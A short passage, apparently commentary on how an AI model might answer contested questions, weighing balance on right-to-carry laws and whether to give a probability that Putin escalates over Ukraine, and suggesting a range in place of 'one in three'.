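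For more balance, the model could give supporters of right-to-carry laws more room, perhaps with one sentence on how armed citizens might deter attackers and another on how more guns in public might turn arguments into shootings. That would help a user who wants to understand the debate, but also dropping the estimate would create false balance.

The case for declining to give a number is strongest on Ukraine. "One in three" isn't based on a study, and a user could post it online as "AI says there's a 33% chance" without the caveat that there is little evidence. Someone who favors declining would describe the arguments about deterrence and Putin's aims and leave out the number. A reasonable compromise is to replace "one in three" with "less likely than not, perhaps 15% to 50%". This loses little information, and the range is harder to quote without its uncertainty.
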